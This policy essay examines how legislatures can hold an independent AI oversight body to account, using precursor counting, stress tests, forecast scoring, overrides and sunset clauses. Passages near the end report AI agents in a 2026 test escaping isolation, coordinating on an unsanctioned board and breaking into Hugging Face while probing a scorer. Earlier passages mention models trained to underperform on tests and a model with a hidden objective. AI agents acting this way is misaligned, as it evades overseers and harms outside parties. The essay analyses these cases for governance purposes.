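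Delaying publication works better for hacking than for biology. Google's security researchers normally give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details, and after the fix the details do much less harm. Nobody can issue a fix for the human body, so some biological findings may have to stay secret for decades. But secrets about AI can lose their value quickly. Hassabis told Axios in July that dangerous biological and nuclear abilities could be inside open-source models within 18 months. If so, concealing what one company's model could do would soon protect very little. Under Tucker's precepts, as Money and Banking reprints them, a body given special permission to depart from its usual limits should disclose this "as soon as is safe". A fixed date for reviewing each secret would be stricter, because the body would then have to argue for keeping it secret.

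Publishing the method while hiding the questions lets outsiders check for cheating in a way the other arrangements don't. Suppose the body publishes 100 sample questions with harmless answers, keeps 100 similar ones hidden, and publishes a model's score on each set. If the model answers 20% of the published questions correctly and 60% of the hidden ones, somebody has probably trained it to fail the samples, since chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 14 points. But this check would miss a model trained to give wrong answers on the whole subject, because both scores would be low.

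A legislature could combine several of these, with a public explanation and vote for every model, a secret annex for cleared legislators and judges, and a date for reviewing what remains secret. But the people endangered by a lax decision would still have nobody to speak for them in closed hearings, while the developer could argue its side using what it knows about its model. In Britain a government law officer, usually the Attorney General, appoints security-cleared lawyers, called special advocates, to represent the interests of people who can't see the secret evidence against them. In a closed hearing about an AI model, a special advocate could instead represent the public and argue that the body had been too permissive.

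## How can a body be held to account for a disaster that has never happened?

A body can give good reasons for every decision and still be bad at its job. Legislators can check a central bank against the inflation figures each month, but the absence of an AI disaster doesn't show that the body meant to prevent one is doing its job well. The body may be useless but lucky, or the danger may have been small all along.

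### What ten quiet years prove

Suppose ten years pass without a disaster. The chance of that is about 90% (0.99¹⁰) if the yearly risk is 1%, and about 60% if it is 5%. Ten quiet years are therefore only 1.5 times as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one. A legislator who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should now be 60% confident in the lower one, which is hardly enough to settle which is right.

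Ruling out a yearly risk of 1% with 95% confidence would take 299 years without a disaster, because a shorter run would still have a more than 5% chance of occurring at that level of risk. This assumes the risk stays the same. AI models change every few months, so a decade without a disaster under old models is weak evidence about the next decade.

More time wouldn't solve the whole problem either:

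| The body is | Yearly risk without it | Yearly risk with it | Chance of ten quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 5% | 1% | 90% |
| Useless but lucky | 5% | 5% | 60% |
| Unnecessary | 1% | 1% | 90% |

Given enough time, a disaster would show that a useless body had failed. But if no disaster occurred, no record, however long, would show whether the body had prevented one or had never been needed, because the two cases differ only in what would have happened without it.

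A disaster is stronger evidence than the absence of one, but people will probably read too much into it. A disaster in the first year is five times as likely at an annual risk of 5% as at 1%. Yet a body that keeps the annual risk at 1% still has about a one in ten chance of a disaster within ten years.

### Why prevention goes unrewarded

In evidence printed in the Industry and Regulators Committee's *Parliamentary scrutiny of regulators* (2022), Paul Tucker, a former Bank of England official, recalled that the Bank came under heavy criticism when the bank BCCI failed in the early 1990s. Its governor, Robin Leigh-Pemberton, thought the criticism was deserved. During the same period he prevented Midland Bank from failing, but got no credit because he couldn't talk about it. His colleague Eddie George contained a crisis among small banks, and senior civil servants complained that he had overreacted.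 Tucker suggests that such complaints encouraged officials to do too little in 2007.

Voters seem to behave much the same way. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with votes in about 3,100 American counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It allowed for national swings and looked at changes within each county, so that places that always flood or always vote Republican wouldn't distort the result. Where relief spending rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points. Preparedness spending, such as on flood defences, had no detectable effect on votes, although each dollar prevented an estimated $15 of future damage. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

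The $15 is an average, and an extra dollar would probably achieve less, because governments tend to fund the most urgent projects first. Voters rewarded relief only when it came as payments to individuals, so they may have been grateful for the money rather than judging how well the government handled disasters.

A disaster can make people care about prevention, but the effect may not last. Healy and Malhotra cite surveys from New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina flooded the city in 2005. In late 2006, 30% of residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters named flood protection as their top concern. The questions were worded differently, which probably explains part of the fall.

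*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) disputes the idea that voters don't value prevention. In its 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Ballot measures on disaster prevention also passed as often as other ballot measures. The paper's explanation for why voters don't reward politicians for prevention is that they rarely hear about it, whereas relief follows disasters that get heavy news coverage. This fits with Healy and Malhotra's results, since people can want prevention and still not notice which politician provided it. It also suggests that an AI body could keep public support by making its work visible in quiet years.

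Without that, the pressure on legislators will be lopsided. A company whose model the body has blocked will complain immediately and put a figure on its losses, while anyone whose life the decision saved won't know it. After several quiet years, cutting the body's budget or loosening its lines will seem sensible. Officials may be too cautious because they fear being blamed for a disaster, but their caution won't necessarily offset the pressure on legislators.

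### Were the Year 2000 repairs necessary?

Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and engineers feared that on 1 January 2000 these programs would treat the year as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Very little went wrong, and people have argued ever since about whether the repairs worked or the money was wasted.

Sceptics, including the Australian economist John Quiggin, pointed out that countries and small businesses that had done much less also had few serious problems. Defenders replied that these places often relied less on old computers and benefited from software that manufacturers had already fixed for everybody. Some errors still got through, including one in a Sheffield hospital computer that miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong Down's syndrome screening results.

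Engineers preparing for Y2K could set a computer's clock forward and watch what happened. If the payroll system crashed, it needed repairing, however little went wrong elsewhere. Such tests couldn't show whether the whole effort was worth the money, but they did show which machines needed work. A body overseeing AI can't set the clock forward, but it can look for the same sort of evidence about particular dangers and safeguards instead of pointing to the absence of a disaster.

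### Waiting for a bank to fail

Bank supervisors rarely give legislators evidence of that kind, which is why Tucker calls the arrangement a "trust us" regime. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve disclosed in its own review that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. If Congress had known the number before the collapse, it might have asked why supervisors weren't forcing the bank to act.

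Even a failure doesn't always show that a regulator has done its job badly. In a 2013 speech, the Bank of England said that Britain's new bank supervisor was not seeking a "zero failure regime", and that individual firms had to be able to fail as long as they could close in an orderly way. A firm's collapse may therefore mean that the system is working. Similarly, if the law told an AI body to prevent mass casualties, a fraud committed with a model it had cleared wouldn't show that the body had made a mistake.

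### Counting near misses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assesses the safety of reactors without waiting for a meltdown. Since 1979 its accident precursor programme has examined equipment failures and operators' mistakes and estimated the probability that each would lead to reactor core damage, given what had already gone wrong. An event is a precursor if that probability was at least 1 in 1,000,000, and a significant precursor if it was at least 1 in 1,000.

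In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. NRC analysts put the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000. Such estimates let legislators measure the danger in a year when nobody was hurt. If a regulator finds four events in one year that each had a 0.5% chance of becoming a disaster, the risk of a disaster that year was about 2%.

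An earlier event at the same plant shows why somebody has to act on precursors. In September 1977 a valve stuck open, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. Eighteen months later a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the operators there made the same mistake, and part of the core melted.

If legislators judge a body by how few near misses it reports, it has a reason to find fewer. Its analysts might put the risk from an embarrassing event at 9 in 10,000, just below the level that counts as significant. Companies can also fail to report near misses. The United States reduces this problem in aviation by letting pilots report confidentially to NASA, which can't punish them, and by waiving some penalties for those who promptly report an honest mistake. A rising count may mean that people have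 become more willing to report, so it isn't necessarily bad news.

### Stress tests, for companies and for the body itself

A stress test produces a finding before a crisis happens. *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, a speech by Federal Reserve governor Barr (2025), describes the first such American test, in 2009. Supervisors estimated what a deeper recession would do to 19 large financial institutions and told ten of them to raise $75 billion in total. Nine of them found private money within six months.

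Banks soon learned to game the tests. In the late 2010s some bought short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, yet buying them cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. They offered little real protection, because renewing them in a downturn would have become prohibitively expensive. Barr opposes a plan to publish the Federal Reserve's models for comment, partly because it would make such tricks easier. He also expects banks to object only to the parts that raise their capital requirements, so each round of comments would weaken the test. AI developers would have the same incentive to object only to tests that are too strict.

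Supervisors can also choose the wrong scenario. The Federal Reserve's 2022 stress tests didn't include a jump in interest rates, according to Bloomberg's *Summers, Tarullo Slam Stress-Test Failures, Urge Deposit Clarity*. Rising rates then helped bring down Silicon Valley Bank. The bank wasn't tested that year, because transition rules delayed the first test for banks that had recently grown large enough to be tested, but the scenario would have missed its main weakness anyway. Somebody other than the supervisors should therefore choose at least some of the scenarios.

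Legislators can also arrange tests of the body itself. In 2015 undercover investigators got fake weapons and explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, according to leaked results. Counting hijackings would not have revealed that. An AI body's auditors could give its testers a model with a hidden dangerous ability and see whether they find it. In a similar exercise in 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had much less access to the model, failed. The body could game such exercises by learning of them in advance and assigning its best people, so the auditors would have to disguise their model as an ordinary submission.

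### Scoring forecasts

A body that estimates risks can make some predictions that prove right or wrong within months. It might give the probability that outside testers will break a model's safeguards within 30 days, or that criminals will use the model in a confirmed attack on a hospital within a year. Between 2011 and 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence services ran tournaments in which thousands of people gave probabilities for world events, and scored their accuracy.

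The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. Suppose three out of ten possible events happen. A body that gave each event a 10% chance scores 0.25, while one that gave each a 30% chance scores 0.21. If this pattern repeats year after year, legislators can tell that the first body underestimates danger.

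The easiest way for the body to cheat is to choose questions with nearly certain answers, so an outside panel should set the questions. A bigger limitation is that a body that forecasts small events well may still forecast disasters badly, and disasters are too rare to score. If nothing happens, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and one of 0.1% scores 0.000001, a difference that tells legislators nothing useful. And when the body blocks a model, nobody can check its forecasts of what would have happened if the model had been released.

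### Checking the method, and both kinds of mistake

Reviewers can judge whether officials used a sound method without knowing how the risk turned out. In 2016, when no big bank was failing, Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, examined the Federal Reserve's stress tests and made 17 recommendations. About two years later the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that wanted more openness about the tests, complained that many of the recommendations still hadn't been carried out. A body can also choose friendly reviewers or give them a narrow question. Legislators can guard against these problems by appointing the reviewers and publishing a list of the recommendations the body hasn't yet carried out.

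For AI, such reviews will be better at finding errors than at confirming that a method works. Ziosi and colleagues describe a lack of stable scientific consensus, and a reviewer who shares the testers' assumptions may miss the same dangers.

If reviewers look only for dangers that the body missed, it can protect itself by blocking everything. Drug regulation has produced well-known examples of both missing dangers and blocking too much. In the early 1960s an American official, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in countries that had allowed it. In 1980 Congress's auditors reported that slow approvals were delaying important new drugs, some of which were already available abroad. In each case, other countries' different decisions showed what the American one had prevented or delayed.

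Foreign comparisons will be harder for AI, because a model that one country allows can affect people everywhere. Auditors could instead take 20 models that the body allowed and 20 that it blocked, remove the verdicts and give the evidence to a new team to judge. If the new team would have released eight of the blocked models and blocked one of the allowed ones, the body is evidently more cautious than the team. Whether it is *too* cautious depends on how much worse a missed danger is than a needless restriction. The legislature should have told the body how to weigh the two.

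Companies may hold back models that they expect to fail, so this audit would miss some of the harm from a line that is too strict. The body could also make its record look balanced by approving many models that nobody worried about. Auditors should therefore sample mainly from cases near the line.

### The AI incidents of 2026 as precursors

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

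The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI established that its own agents were probably responsible. An NRC analyst would note that delay, the failed isolation, and the monitoring that didn't catch the failure in time, and would then ask what had prevented a worse outcome. Part of the answer seems to be that the agents weren't after anything more harmful, and nobody had designed that as a safeguard.

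Nobody can give this incident a figure like 6 in 1,000. Engineers know the steps from a stuck valve to a melted core, but nobody has a well-tested account of how a group of AI agents might cause a catastrophe. For now, a body could record which safeguards failed and which held in each incident, and report to legislators if the same safeguard keeps failing.

The UK AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs. If each came from a different run, that is about 16% of runs, with a 95% interval from roughly 10% to 23%. Repeating the same tests on later models would show whether developers were getting better at keeping models within their instructions. But the count can't be turned into a yearly risk of disaster, because it doesn't distinguish trivial breaches from serious ones, and a test designed to tempt a model will probably produce more breaches than ordinary use.

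These incidents can't count for or against an independent body that draws capability lines, because no such body existed. They do show what legislators would need to ask it. The break-in at Hugging Face involved an unreleased model, so a body responsible only for releases could have reported no failures in July. Its record would mean much more if it also covered what developers do with models before release. The break-in also began during a test of dangerous abilities. The body would run such tests itself, so it should have to report its own near misses as well as everyone else's.

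It may be true that nobody died and the safeguards that mattered held, but somebody could have argued the same after the valve stuck at Davis-Besse in 1977.

### Do legislators have the skill to judge?

Somebody in the legislature has to understand the evidence that all these methods produce. Rost (2026) points out in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that delegation works because the legislature can monitor the body, assess its performance and take the power back. He is mainly worried about giving authority to AI systems far more capable than people, but a milder version of the problem already arises when legislators assess experts who are themselves struggling to understand the models.

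The US Congress had a specialist staff for such questions, the Office of Technology Assessment, but stopped funding it in 1995. The Government Accountability Office has since built up its own science and technology team, which could review an AI body's methods. More expert staff would help, but Tucker warned the Industry and Regulators Committee against copying the American system too closely. Senate staff often drive the questioning, and many later become members of the commissions their committees oversee. A staff member who hopes for a seat on the AI body might not want to embarrass it, so the law could require a waiting period before staff can become members.

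Tucker thinks British hearings on interest rates work partly because economic journalists watch them and would notice if the committee did a poor job. He rarely sees newspaper articles about hearings with other regulators. He suggests that regulators submit ten to fifteen pages before each hearing on what has gone well, what has gone badly and what their priorities are, though he expects them to try to overwhelm the committee with annexes.

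Some of the most useful questions don't require technical knowledge. Tucker gives the example of Britain's cap on household energy prices. A committee could have asked what would happen if wholesale prices rose above the cap. Wholesale prices did so in 2021, and more than two dozen energy suppliers failed. A legislator could ask an AI body what it would do if it cleared a model, thousands of people downloaded it, and somebody found a dangerous ability that the tests had missed.

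Recognising a bad answer takes more skill. The members' votes can help, as they did at the Bank of England, where Tucker remembers committee hearings focusing on the people who had voted with the minority. A legislator who can't tell whether a test was sound can ask the member who voted against the model what was wrong with it, and then ask the others to reply.

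## How can elected politicians take the power back?

Questioning experts achieves little if legislators can't act on the answers, and voters permanently lose control of any decision that nobody can reverse. An override lets politicians set aside a single decision. A sunset clause ends the body's powers on a set date unless the legislature renews them. Legislators can also repeal the whole statute. But each of these makes the body's promises less believable. If a minister can reverse a ruling with a phone call, companies will try to guess what the minister wants and ignore the experts.

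### How many people have to agree?

Kenneth Rogoff's referees asked why a government that breaks its promises about inflation would keep its promise to leave the central bank alone. Philip Keefer and David Stasavage answered in *The Limits of Delegation* (2003) that it depends on how many "veto players", such as a second chamber, a coalition partner or a president, must agree to undo the arrangement. They found that legal independence went with lower inflation only in countries with several veto players. Governments in those countries were also less likely to replace the central bank's governor for political reasons.

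Suppose that in any year each veto player has a 50% chance of wanting to overturn the central bank's independence. With one veto player, the bank has a 50% chance of losing its independence that year. With three who decide separately, the chance is 12.5%, because all three must agree. But if all three belong to the same party and vote together, the chance is 50% again.

Veto players protect bad institutions as well as good ones, but only if politicians have no easier way around them. Repealing an American regulator's statute requires the agreement of the House, the Senate and usually the president, but since *Trump v. Slaughter* the president alone can dismiss the members of most regulators.

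Whether politicians would want to undo the delegation also matters. Dovis, Kirpalani and Sublet model a country in which two factions with different preferences take turns in power. In their model, a narrow mandate is credible if it corrects for time inconsistency, but not if politicians want something different from what society wants. That makes sense, because a government that shares society's goals but is tempted to break its promise still loses something when people stop believing it. So an AI capability line should last longer if both parties want it but are tempted to relax it than if one party never wanted it.

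### Deciding once or deciding repeatedly

In *Our Money* (2024), Leah Downey argues that people keep control over policy only if their legislature regularly uses its power over it, so the power to repeal a delegation is not enough. She would still employ experts, but legislators would repeatedly revisit the terms of the delegation. One reason to agree is that a parliament that has left monetary policy alone for thirty years will have few members or staff who know how to change it.

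American lawyers have a similar worry about old statutes. Agencies can use a broad law for purposes that the Congress that passed it never anticipated and today's Congress might not support (Adler and Walker 2023). The Commerce Department did something like this in June 2026, when it applied export controls to Anthropic's models. Adler and Walker want Congress to resume reauthorizing regulatory statutes regularly, with sunset clauses where it needs an incentive, though they accept that this would do more harm than good in some fields.

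Frequent votes would bring the commitment problem back. If Congress voted on interest rates every year, employers and unions would base their wage agreements on what they expected the next Congress to want. A vote every five years on the mandate alone would do much less damage, since most wage agreements would expire before the next vote. That schedule would be less reassuring to an AI developer deciding whether to build a data centre that will run for fifteen years.

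Defenders of independence can also argue that a legislature consents to any arrangement it could repeal but doesn't. This is fairly convincing in Britain, where a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass a repeal. It is weaker in the United States, where a repeal usually needs 60 of the 100 senators, so an independent body can survive for years even if most legislators oppose it.

In *Delegation, Time, and Congressional Capacity*, Pierce (2023) makes the more practical objection that the modern Congress has no capacity to legislate. If he is right, forcing it to decide repeatedly will mostly produce missed deadlines.

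### An override that works without being used

Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) showed how a government could keep some control without constantly interfering. In her model, the government appoints a strict central banker of the kind Rogoff proposed, but can still dismiss the banker if it accepts some harm to itself. The same reasoning applies to overriding one of the banker's decisions.

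Suppose a government would lose 3 points by overriding the central bank, through lost votes and nervous investors. After a small shock, imposing its own policy would gain it only 2, so the bank can ignore it. After a severe shock, imposing its own policy would gain it 8, so if the bank stood firm, the government would override it and come out 5 ahead. The bank would rather give some ground than lose control entirely, so it moves towards the government's policy until an override would gain the government only 3. The government then has no reason to override the bank, and policy is still somewhat stricter than the government would like.

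The result depends on the cost:

| Cost of an override | After a shock that makes it worth 2 | After a shock that makes it worth 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bank yields until the gain is 1 | The bank yields until the gain is 1 |
| 3 | The bank keeps its policy | The bank yields until the gain is 3 |
| 10 | The bank keeps its policy | The bank keeps its policy |

If overrides cost too little, ministers effectively set interest rates. If they cost too much, the power is useless in an emergency.

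In *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, Mihov and Sibert (2002) object that no government can precisely choose this cost or how strict its central banker will be. The public must also believe that the government would step in during an emergency, and only then, yet people rarely agree on what counts as one.

They suggest that a committee can produce a similar result without any minister. In their model, two members serve overlapping terms. Some members always vote for zero inflation, while others would like to use surprise inflation to raise output, and the public can't tell which kind a new member is. A new member who would like to use surprise inflation therefore votes strictly at first, to gain a reputation for toughness that will be useful later. After a large enough shock, that member would rather help the economy than keep the reputation, and votes accordingly.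 This would probably work less well for AI, because most people qualified to judge dangerous models have already said publicly how worried they are.

### Four override laws

Canada adopted its override after a dispute between the government and the central bank. In 1961 John Diefenbaker's government wanted to remove the governor of the Bank of Canada, James Coyne, who had publicly criticised its economic policy. It had no legal way to direct him, so it introduced a bill declaring his job vacant. The House of Commons passed the bill, the Senate rejected it, and Coyne resigned. His successor, Louis Rasminsky, insisted that the government must be able to give the bank a formal public instruction, and this became law in 1967.

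Four countries have put such a power in law:

| Law | What the government can change | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of Canada Act | Monetary policy, for a stated period | It must publish the instruction and lay it before Parliament |
| Bank of England Act 1998 | Monetary policy, in "extreme economic circumstances" | The order ends after 28 days unless both Houses approve it, and after three months in any case |
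| Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 1989 | The bank's objective, for up to 12 months | It must make a formal order |
| Australia's Reserve Bank Act 1959 | The bank's policy | It must give both Houses the order and each side's account of the dispute |

Mihov and Sibert count New Zealand's law as giving ministers an override, but an Australian Treasury official told a parliamentary committee in 2024 that New Zealand had no such power. They may disagree because the 1989 Act let ministers replace the bank's goal but left the bank to choose the interest rate.

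None of the four governments has ever used these powers. That fits Lohmann's model, in which the threat of using them is enough to influence the bank, but it would also fit a model in which the powers were too embarrassing to use and the banks ignored them. Australia provides slightly better evidence. According to Desi Australia (2025), governments there sometimes considered an override, and each time either the government or the bank backed down, or they compromised.

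### Australia's attempt to abolish its override

An independent review of the Reserve Bank of Australia recommended abolishing the power. According to the *Introduction* to the Australian Parliament's inquiry into the bill, the review argued that countries whose governments had interfered in monetary policy had higher inflation and weaker economies as a result. But those governments did interfere, so their record is weak evidence against a power that nobody has used.

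The Parliament of Australia's *Views on the bill* records that several witnesses defended the override. The economist Steven Hamilton recalled that the treasurer, Ted Theodore, wanted to spend more during the Depression, but the head of the Commonwealth Bank, then the central bank, refused to lend the government the money, and the government had no way to overrule him. Ian Macfarlane, a former governor of the Reserve Bank, warned that without a procedure, a government in a crisis would push through "hastily put together legislation". Diefenbaker's bill supports his point. Richard Denniss of the Australia Institute, a think tank, argued that ministers without an open way to overrule the bank would pressure its board members in private.

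Denniss's argument is weaker than it looks, because an override makes a dispute public only when a government uses it. If governments threatened an override and then compromised, they put pressure on the bank without the public seeing the statements that the law requires from both sides.

Gordon de Brouwer, who had served on the review, pointed out that Parliament could still overrule the bank by passing a law. He objected to a power that belonged mainly to ministers. That objection was probably the best argument for repeal, but Britain's law addresses it by requiring both Houses to approve an order. Australia could have copied that requirement instead of abolishing the power.

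The Australian Greens complained that the panel members had based the recommendation only on conversations with each other, and described the panel as one group of unaccountable technocrats giving more power to another. The government gave way in November 2024 to get its other reforms through the Senate. AAP's *Reserve Bank dual boards finally get green light* reports that the Greens had earlier wanted the government to use the override to force a cut in interest rates, and that the government refused. Defenders of the power had described it as a last resort for national emergencies, but the Greens wanted to use it in response to borrowers' discontent.

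Australia's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms) Act 2024* removed only one subsection of the override provision. It also requires the monetary policy board to keep the government informed about its policy, which may let them settle a disagreement before it becomes a dispute.

### Do expiry dates bring real reviews?

Politicians have to act to override a body's decision, whereas under a sunset clause the body loses its power unless they act to renew it. The best recent test of a sunset clause is Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. The agencies also collect messages that Americans exchange with those foreigners, and the FBI can search them.

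Congress passed Section 702 in 2008 and renewed it every time it was due to expire until 2026. It also used renewals to change the law. Since 2024, the law has required officials to approve searches for Americans' messages, justify them in writing and keep records, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*.

In April 2026 the House of Representatives voted after midnight on renewing Section 702, a surveillance law, first for five years and then for 18 months. Both renewals failed after about 20 Republicans joined most Democrats in opposing them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate extends surveillance powers until April 30 after longer renewal collapsed* (2026). Congress extended the law for ten days instead. On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal with monthly reviews of every FBI search for an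 American's information. The same bill included a ban on the Federal Reserve issuing a digital currency, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* The Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill.

By then the dispute was about an appointment as well as surveillance. President Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing official, as acting director of national intelligence, and Democrats refused to renew the law while he held the post. On 11 June the House rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198, and the law lapsed the next day. Trump later said he would oppose a renewal unless Congress also passed his elections bill.

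Yet the surveillance continued. A special court approves the programme for a year at a time, and the statute lets an approval run its full term even if the law lapses. The latest approval lasts until 17 March 2027. Before the law lapsed, Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, warned that there would be lawsuits and that collection might stop (Shutt, *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves*). But in November Jay Clayton, who had replaced Pulte, told a hearing that collection had not fallen substantially.

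Clayton still wanted a quick renewal, in case internet companies stopped complying. Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees also wanted one before the new Congress met in January, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). They considered attaching it to a larger bill that Congress had to pass, but reform groups objected that legislators would then get no separate vote on whether to require warrants. By 18 November, nobody had decided whether the renewal would go into the annual defence bill (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026).

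Legislators also lacked some of the evidence. When the court approved the programme in March, it reportedly objected to search filters that let analysts access Americans' messages without the required approval and records. The government had until 13 September to publish the ruling or a summary. Two Democratic senators complained in late October that it had published neither.

So the expiry date forced Congress to examine the programme in detail, which supports Adler and Walker. Pierce can reply that Congress still couldn't reach a decision. It also spent much of its time bargaining over an appointment, an elections bill and a digital currency.

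Other expiry dates have hardly any effect. Congress's authorization of spending for the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American markets in futures and other derivatives, expired in September 2013. For more than a decade afterwards, Congress funded the agency every year without renewing the authorization. The agency's legal powers had no expiry date, so it carried on. Such lapses are common. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that Congress provided more than $500 billion in 2024 for activities whose authorizations had expired.

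American states have tried sunset laws on a larger scale. Colorado passed the first in 1976, and about three dozen states followed within a few years. Several later repealed or suspended their laws, partly because the reviews took a lot of work and led to few closures. Texas kept its law. Most state agencies there expire, usually after 12 years, unless the legislature renews them, and a commission with its own staff reviews each agency before the legislature decides. In 2009, after a harsh review, Texas let its regulator of home builders expire six years after creating it.

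In 2017 the lieutenant governor of Texas, Dan Patrick, held up a bill to stop the state medical board and several other agencies from expiring, because he wanted a special session on other matters, including which toilets transgender people could use. He got the session, and legislators renewed the agencies there. The threat worked because nobody seriously wanted Texas to stop licensing doctors. An AI body whose powers were about to expire would give the same leverage to someone with an unrelated demand.

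### The European Union's automatic renewal

Article 97 of the EU's AI Act already puts a time limit on the European Commission's power to change the Act's computing threshold. The Commission has this power, along with several other delegated powers, for five years from 1 August 2024. It must report on how it has used them at least nine months before the term ends, so by about the end of October 2028. The powers then renew automatically for another five years unless the European Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the term ends.

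This avoids the chaos over Section 702, because nothing lapses by accident, but the powers can continue for decades without anybody voting for them. Downey would presumably want a vote, though the report at least gives legislators a reason to look at the powers again.

Either institution can also revoke the powers at any time, or veto a particular change within three months of being notified of it, a period it can extend to six months. To do either, Parliament needs a majority of all its members, or 361 of 720, so abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting against. The Council needs a qualified majority, well over half of the member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

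EU governments have used this kind of veto in other fields. In March 2019 they unanimously rejected the Commission's list of 23 countries and territories with weak controls on money laundering. They said the Commission had not compiled it transparently. But the list included Saudi Arabia and four American territories, and the Saudi and American governments had lobbied against it. A change to the AI threshold that affected American companies might well attract similar lobbying.

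Politicians can block the Commission under Article 97, but they can't easily replace its figure with their own, because that would take an ordinary law, which normally only the Commission can propose. If they revoked the Commission's power, any changes it had already made would remain in force, and the threshold would stay at its last value while AI kept changing. The Commission could still designate individual models as risky under a separate power.

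The three-month wait applies whether the Commission wants to raise or lower the threshold. This is a drawback if a dangerous model just below the threshold is about to come out.

### A mistake that nobody can undo

A body that wrongly blocks a model can allow it the next month, but if it wrongly lets a developer publish a model's weights, no later decision can get the copies back. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that when one choice is permanent and more information is coming, waiting can be worthwhile even if acting now seems better than never acting.

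Suppose a new model would bring benefits of 10 a year for three years but has a 10% chance of being dangerous. A year of testing would show whether it is. If it is dangerous, publishing its weights would cause harm of 200. If the developer instead kept the model on its own servers and withdrew it after a year, the harm would be 60.

| Choice | Result if safe (90%) | Result if dangerous (10%) | Average |
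|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 30 | 30 − 200 = −170 | 10 |
| Test for a year, then publish only if safe | 20 | 0 | 18 |
| Offer it on the developer's servers now, and withdraw it if dangerous | 30 | 10 − 60 = −50 | 22 |

Publishing the weights now is better than never releasing the model, waiting is better than publishing now, and releasing the model in a form the developer can withdraw is best. These figures are invented, and the ranking depends on what people learn in the meantime. If nobody learned anything from the year of testing, waiting and then publishing the weights anyway would average 0.

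The two kinds of mistake also differ less than they seem to. A body can lift a restriction, but it can't bring back a patient who died waiting for a drug or a small developer that went bankrupt. A company can't fully recall a model on its own servers either, because thieves may have stolen the weights, and users keep whatever the model has already told them.

### Should loosening a line be harder than tightening it?

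Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse proposed requiring a larger majority for irreversible decisions. Legislators could extend that requirement to every loosening of a capability line, but this would make lines too strict over time. Suppose a line is too strict, and each of five members independently has a 60% chance of realising it. If loosening the line takes three votes, the chance of correcting the mistake at any one meeting is about 68%. If it takes four, the chance falls to about 34%. Tightening a line that is too loose would still take only three votes.

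A better rule would depend on whether a decision is reversible. A simple majority of the body could let vetted customers use a model on the developer's servers, because the body can end their access if something goes wrong. Publishing the weights would need four votes out of five. A tighter line would take effect at once but expire after six months unless the members voted for it again and gave full reasons. This would stop restrictions from surviving merely because nobody had reviewed them.

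When Parliament votes on an override should depend on whether the override can be reversed. Under British law, the government's order to the Bank of England takes effect first, and Parliament votes within 28 days. This works for interest rates because a bad order does limited damage before Parliament can end it. But if a minister overruled an AI body and allowed a developer to publish a model's weights, a vote four weeks later couldn't undo the release, so Parliament would have to approve that kind of override in advance.

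A minister who wanted to block a model that the body had allowed could act first and seek Parliament's approval afterwards. But ministers could misuse this power against a company they disliked, as critics of the June 2026 order feared. The minister should have to publish reasons, and the block should end automatically if Parliament doesn't approve it.

Lohmann's reasoning suggests that the threat of an override would influence the body too. If a government badly wanted a model released, the body might offer access on the developer's servers to make an override less worthwhile. That would be a reasonable compromise, but dropping some of its safety tests would be much worse, because the public might never find out.

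### What happens to a line when the body's powers expire?

If every line expired with the body's powers, developers who disliked a line would only have to block the renewal of those powers. In the US, 41 of the 100 senators can usually block a bill. A lapse of a single day would be enough time to publish a dangerous model's weights.

If the lines stayed in force forever, as EU thresholds do after a revocation, the sunset clause would achieve much less. Politicians who liked the existing lines would have no reason to hurry, and nobody could correct an outdated line.

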